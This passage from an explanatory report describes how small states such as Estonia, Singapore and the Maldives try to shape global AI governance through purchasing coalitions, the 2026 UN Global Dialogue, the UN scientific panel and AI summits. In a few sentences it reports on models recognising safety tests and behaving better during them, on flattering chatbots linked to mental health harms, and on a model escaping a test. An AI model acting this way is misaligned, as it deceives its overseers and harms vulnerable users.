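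Members could more credibly threaten to withhold purchases. Suppose ten governments agreed to buy AI agents only from developers that promised to tell all ten about serious incidents within three days. The governments could easily follow through if several developers wanted the contracts, because they could buy from one that accepted. Members could also check on each other if they published the relevant clause of each contract. Reporting takes a developer little effort, so at least one would probably agree, and its competitors would then have to match it or lose the business.

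The threat would fail if every leading developer refused. Agencies would then have to use weaker models or give in, and those that had built the most work around AI agents would probably give in first. The coalition should therefore ask for things that a developer can easily provide and that are useful to members, such as warnings, test access and notice before it withdraws a model. If the ten governments demanded that a developer delay its next frontier model by six months, the developer would lose far more by agreeing than by giving up their contracts.

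## Chairing and hosting UN talks and AI summits

A small state can also influence talks by running them. Large powers may accept a chair that has no frontier developers to protect and is too weak to threaten them. The job also requires diplomats rather than frontier compute. Estonia co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in 2027.

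### What a chair controls

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg traces a chair's influence to two advantages. The chair controls procedure, including the order of subjects, the list of speakers and often the draft under discussion. The chair also learns in private what each delegation could accept, which delegations hide from each other because revealing it would weaken their bargaining position.

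For example, one government might demand that developers report serious AI incidents within a day but be willing to settle for a week. Another might ask for a month but accept anything over five days. Neither knows that they could agree, but a chair who has spoken to both can propose six days. If the second government would reject every deadline, the chair cannot make either government change its mind and can only postpone the issue or find wording vague enough for both to accept.

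A chair's mandate limits it further. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Dialogue, left many of the main decisions to others:

| Decision about the first Dialogue | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Two days at most, in Geneva, beside an existing UN meeting | General Assembly |
| Seven subjects, all of them civilian | General Assembly |
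| How to group the subjects into sessions | Co-chairs, after consultations |
| What the summary presents as common ground | Co-chairs |
| Whether the Dialogue continues in the long run | General Assembly, later |

When Singapore's ambassador chaired the UN cyber talks, every state had to accept the final text. The co-chairs of the AI Dialogue could write their summary more freely because nobody had to approve it, but no government promised to do anything it mentions.

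Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution, during which the planned outcome became weaker. The United Nations' July draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), called for "negotiations" on a "declaration" about priorities for international AI governance, which companies and other organisations could also endorse. The version that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in August replaced these with "consultations" on "common understandings", and assigned them to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. The first co-chairs therefore had no treaty or declaration to negotiate.

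### Six months of consultations

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs for 2026 were Estonia's UN ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, and El Salvador's, Egriselda López, who also chairs the new UN body on cyber security. Tammsaar said at their press conference that they had worked on the event for 248 days (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, automatic transcript).

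From January they consulted governments, companies, researchers and civic groups, online and in several regions. They circulated an early draft of the themes and structure, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*. They also invited governments and others to apply to lead the thematic discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports. They received over 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

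ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Indonesia's minister later summed up the governments' priority in Geneva as "capacity before compliance".

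The two aims overlap, because a country without skilled testers can't check whether a model is safe. They still compete for money and meeting time, and which one ranks higher depends on whose answers are counted. Contributors chose whether to respond, so the submissions aren't a representative sample of world opinion. But if the co-chairs had followed only the governments' answers, they would have ignored most of the people they had invited to contribute.

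Tammsaar and López avoided choosing among the seven subjects by grouping them into four themes, each with its own session. The first covered AI's opportunities and wider effects, the second the gap between rich and poor countries, the third safe and trustworthy AI, and the fourth human rights and oversight. Aneja and Gupta object to putting opportunities and access before safety because they think this order rests on the assumption that more AI is good for a country. They think the first question should be who profits from AI.

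### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on July 6 and 7. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A three-minute statement from every delegation would have taken more than eight hours in total. The co-chairs invited governments to email their statements for publication on the UN's website.

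Secretary-General António Guterres made the most specific request about advanced AI. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them. He also called on companies to pledge to test any system children can reach. Tammsaar, speaking after López, promised less, saying the aim was "not to eliminate differences" but to understand them and find areas of agreement.

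The United States had opposed the project from the beginning. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that American officials rejected all multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, while many other countries sent ministers.

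Strickland said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security that could keep up with events without holding back innovation. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, shows the chair thanking her mid-sentence, presumably because her time had run out. A co-chair from a small state could hold the United States to the same time limit as Chad, but couldn't bring the US position closer to that of the EU, which regulates AI by law.

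#### What the small states said

Estonia's ambassador had to be neutral as co-chair, which made it harder for him to argue for Estonian proposals. He told reporters, though, that Estonia had learned to manage the risks of digital technology while continuing to innovate. A speaker in the session on safe AI cited Estonia's Reason Reserve project as an example of how to identify AI agents and limit what they may do.

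The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement on behalf of all its members, also covered Estonia and Finland. The EU offered to share its experience of regulation and stressed the importance of independent science, but did not propose binding global rules. Finland's own statement called the Dialogue an "inclusive forum", according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*.

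At the Global Dialogue, Singapore described what it was already doing. Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, mentions Singapore's guidelines on AI agents, its work with ISO and IEC on testing generative AI, and the Singapore Consensus. She didn't propose a new duty for states or developers. Singapore called for a UN framework convention on AI safety two months later, outside the Dialogue.

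Other countries' speeches gave some evidence of Singapore's influence. Chile's minister named AI Verify alongside ISO as a standard worth recognising, and proposed an international network of regulatory sandboxes with common rules. Thailand's minister credited Singapore with starting ASEAN's expanded guide to generative AI. These mentions show that other governments know about Singapore's work, but not that they use it to test their own systems.

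The Maldives, which has about half a million people, came closest to speaking for small states in general. Its minister asked the countries that lead in AI to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall". His main concerns were skills, data and public services on remote islands, and he didn't ask for limits on frontier models. Bahrain went further in principle by announcing exploratory work on a study of a possible global AI treaty, though this is still far from a draft treaty.

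### The UN's scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its first report in Geneva. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This limit prevents Americans and Chinese from filling the panel, but most small countries still have no member.

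The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late once the evidence is clear. Tanner and colleagues highlight the report's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind. The report also documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily.

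The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. The resolution also requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to accept the same findings. The panel can explain that a model may recognise a safety test and behave better during it, but it can't advise Estonia to reject a model whose developer relied on such a test.

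A large government can ask its own specialists to turn the findings into policy. Many small ones can't, so the lack of policy recommendations from the panel disadvantages them more. The panel's planned brief on how well different governance instruments work could help, because it can compare the results of voluntary codes and binding laws without telling anyone which to choose. The panel is also preparing briefs on child safety and the environment, and its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue.

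### What the co-chairs wrote

Tammsaar and López published their 18-page summary on September 8, two months after the meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technology, gives the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI could bring great benefits, provided that countries weigh them against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
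- Unequal computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to work together.

None of the four areas of agreement deals specifically with advanced AI. They include no common test for frontier models, no limit on their capabilities and no duty to report incidents. Safety appears only in general references to risks and harms, although most groups outside government had ranked it first. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reports that civil society groups had asked for the summary to include "red lines", such as bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that makes chemical or biological weapons more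 dangerous. The areas of agreement include none of these bans.

The co-chairs' judgment is easiest to see in the passage on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. Yet two of the bloc's members, India and Indonesia, supported human rights in their own speeches. The co-chairs could therefore write in their summary that agreement was emerging, but governments can still deny having agreed to anything.

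Children may have been the easiest subject to agree on. Guterres had made their safety a priority, and Tammsaar was also president of the executive board of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, in 2026. That role may have helped keep the subject prominent, though it probably would have been anyway. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies children as one of the summary's most noticeable themes.

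The co-chairs also left a practical tool, an online Partnerships Hub that lists AI projects looking for partners. Participation is voluntary.

### A commission with company executives

The AI for Good Global Commission, which launched on July 2 and first met on July 8, gives small states a more direct way to meet developers. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, co-chair the commission, which has about 44 members. MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) lists Teo, President Alar Karis of Estonia and President Halla Tómasdóttir of Iceland as members.

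Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic also belong to the commission. A small country's president could therefore ask an executive about access to models or advance warning of a cutoff without first going through the US government. But the commission has no power over companies, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Teo joined at the ITU's invitation, so states have no automatic right to a seat.

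### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 are separate from the UN. The host decides what to call the summit, whom to invite, what to discuss and which text to offer for signature. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and their agendas moved from catastrophic risks towards investment, adoption and development.

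| Summit | Endorsements of a main government text | Small states' part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Singapore, Switzerland and Ireland signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Singapore, Switzerland and New Zealand signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States and Britain | Estonia, Finland and Singapore signed |
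| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first count, including the United States, China and Britain | Singapore co-chaired a ministerial meeting beside the summit |

None of these texts is binding. Each host wrote a different one, so the growing number of endorsements doesn't mean that governments agreed to do more. A host can also drop its predecessor's plans. At Seoul, ministers said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, but France then chose other priorities, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

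Summits have occasionally affected what developers do. In Seoul, 16 of them promised to test their models by attacking them, protect the model weights and publish plans for severe risks, as the ITU recounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such plans, so they had little new to do on that promise. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline. They might have done so eventually, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. No small state set that deadline, although Singapore took part in the Seoul summit.

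Bletchley also had a lasting result, the International AI Safety Report. The UK government announced the scientific review that became the report in its chair's statement, and participating countries provided advisers. Britain could fund and staff the review itself, so it didn't have to wait for all of them to agree on a budget.

Small states without the money to host a summit can chair meetings held alongside one. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired a council meeting of GPAI, an international partnership on AI that works with the OECD, in New Delhi on February 20 (GPAI, 2026). This gave Singapore some influence over GPAI's work, but not over the declaration that India was negotiating.

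#### Switzerland's turn

Switzerland will be the first small state to host one of these summits, in Geneva, where the ITU and many diplomatic missions are based. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes an event after the July Dialogue where Swiss foreign ministry and UNESCO officials argued that companies, researchers and civil society should take part from the start. They also said that governance and human rights should support innovation instead of competing with it.

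These are principles more than an agenda, so Switzerland still has room to shape the summit. It could copy the most successful part of the Seoul summit by asking developers for one specific promise with a date, such as telling all affected governments when a model escapes a test. Developers would find it easier to refuse Switzerland than the EU, but they would be embarrassed to refuse in front of dozens of governments and reporters. A narrow promise would also be easier to check at the following summit than another declaration about trustworthy AI.

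Neutrality may help Switzerland invite both American and Chinese officials. It won't help much if either government sends an adviser instead of a minister, as the United States did to the Dialogue, or tells its companies not to sign.

### An equal seat or more empty text?

One argument for universal talks is that they include countries left out of other forums. Tammsaar said Guterres had told him and López that, not long before, more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN's advantage is that it can bring every country together on formally equal terms. For a country such as the Maldives, which has no frontier developer, EU vote or testing institute, UN talks may be the only AI policy meetings where its minister speaks on the same terms as a German or Chinese minister.

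Estonia and Singapore gain more from running the talks than from having a seat at them, since Estonia already influences binding law through the EU and Singapore votes on international standards. Running the talks brings their diplomats into contact with governments and companies that might otherwise ignore them. But an ambassador with a small staff has less time for other negotiations while chairing.

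Critics answer that equal seats don't produce equal influence. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN has no authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments, and that researchers had documented many of the harms before the Geneva meeting. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits. It would be more useful if governments accepted such duties, but a forum open to every state can't impose them on Washington or Beijing. The Center on International Cooperation says that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept.

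Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, unintentionally gave the critics a good example at the opening press conference when she praised India's response to Grok, a chatbot that people had used to undress women and girls in photographs. By her account, India made clear that the app couldn't operate there with this feature, and the company soon disabled it. Other governments were pressing the company too, but India could threaten to close a market of 1.4 billion people without waiting for a UN text, a threat the Maldives couldn't make alone.

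Even before it becomes binding, a UN text can help a small state. If governments agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, the Maldives can use that definition in a contract instead of writing its own. The four areas of agreement from Geneva are too general for this. To be useful in a contract or a dispute, the next text would have to set out specific duties, such as reporting an incident within a week.

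According to Tanner and colleagues, some experts at a Brookings meeting in July welcomed the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific problem, such as what to do when someone misuses a model with downloadable weights. One expert suggested that the UN should coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new rules.

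### What New York is due to decide

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs as the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people. The president of the General Assembly appointed them on October 16, leaving them less than seven months to prepare.

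They have a harder job than Tammsaar and López because governments will have to accept a text this time. The resolution requires them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The text will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the scientific panel, but it won't be a treaty or set duties for developers. Singapore could use the consultations to build support for its proposed convention or incident-reporting pilot, but the co-chairs have no mandate to negotiate either.

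The Dialogue's future is also undecided. More than 500 of the written submissions contained requests for the process to continue after Geneva, but the resolution names venues only for 2026 and 2027. During the review, in the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.
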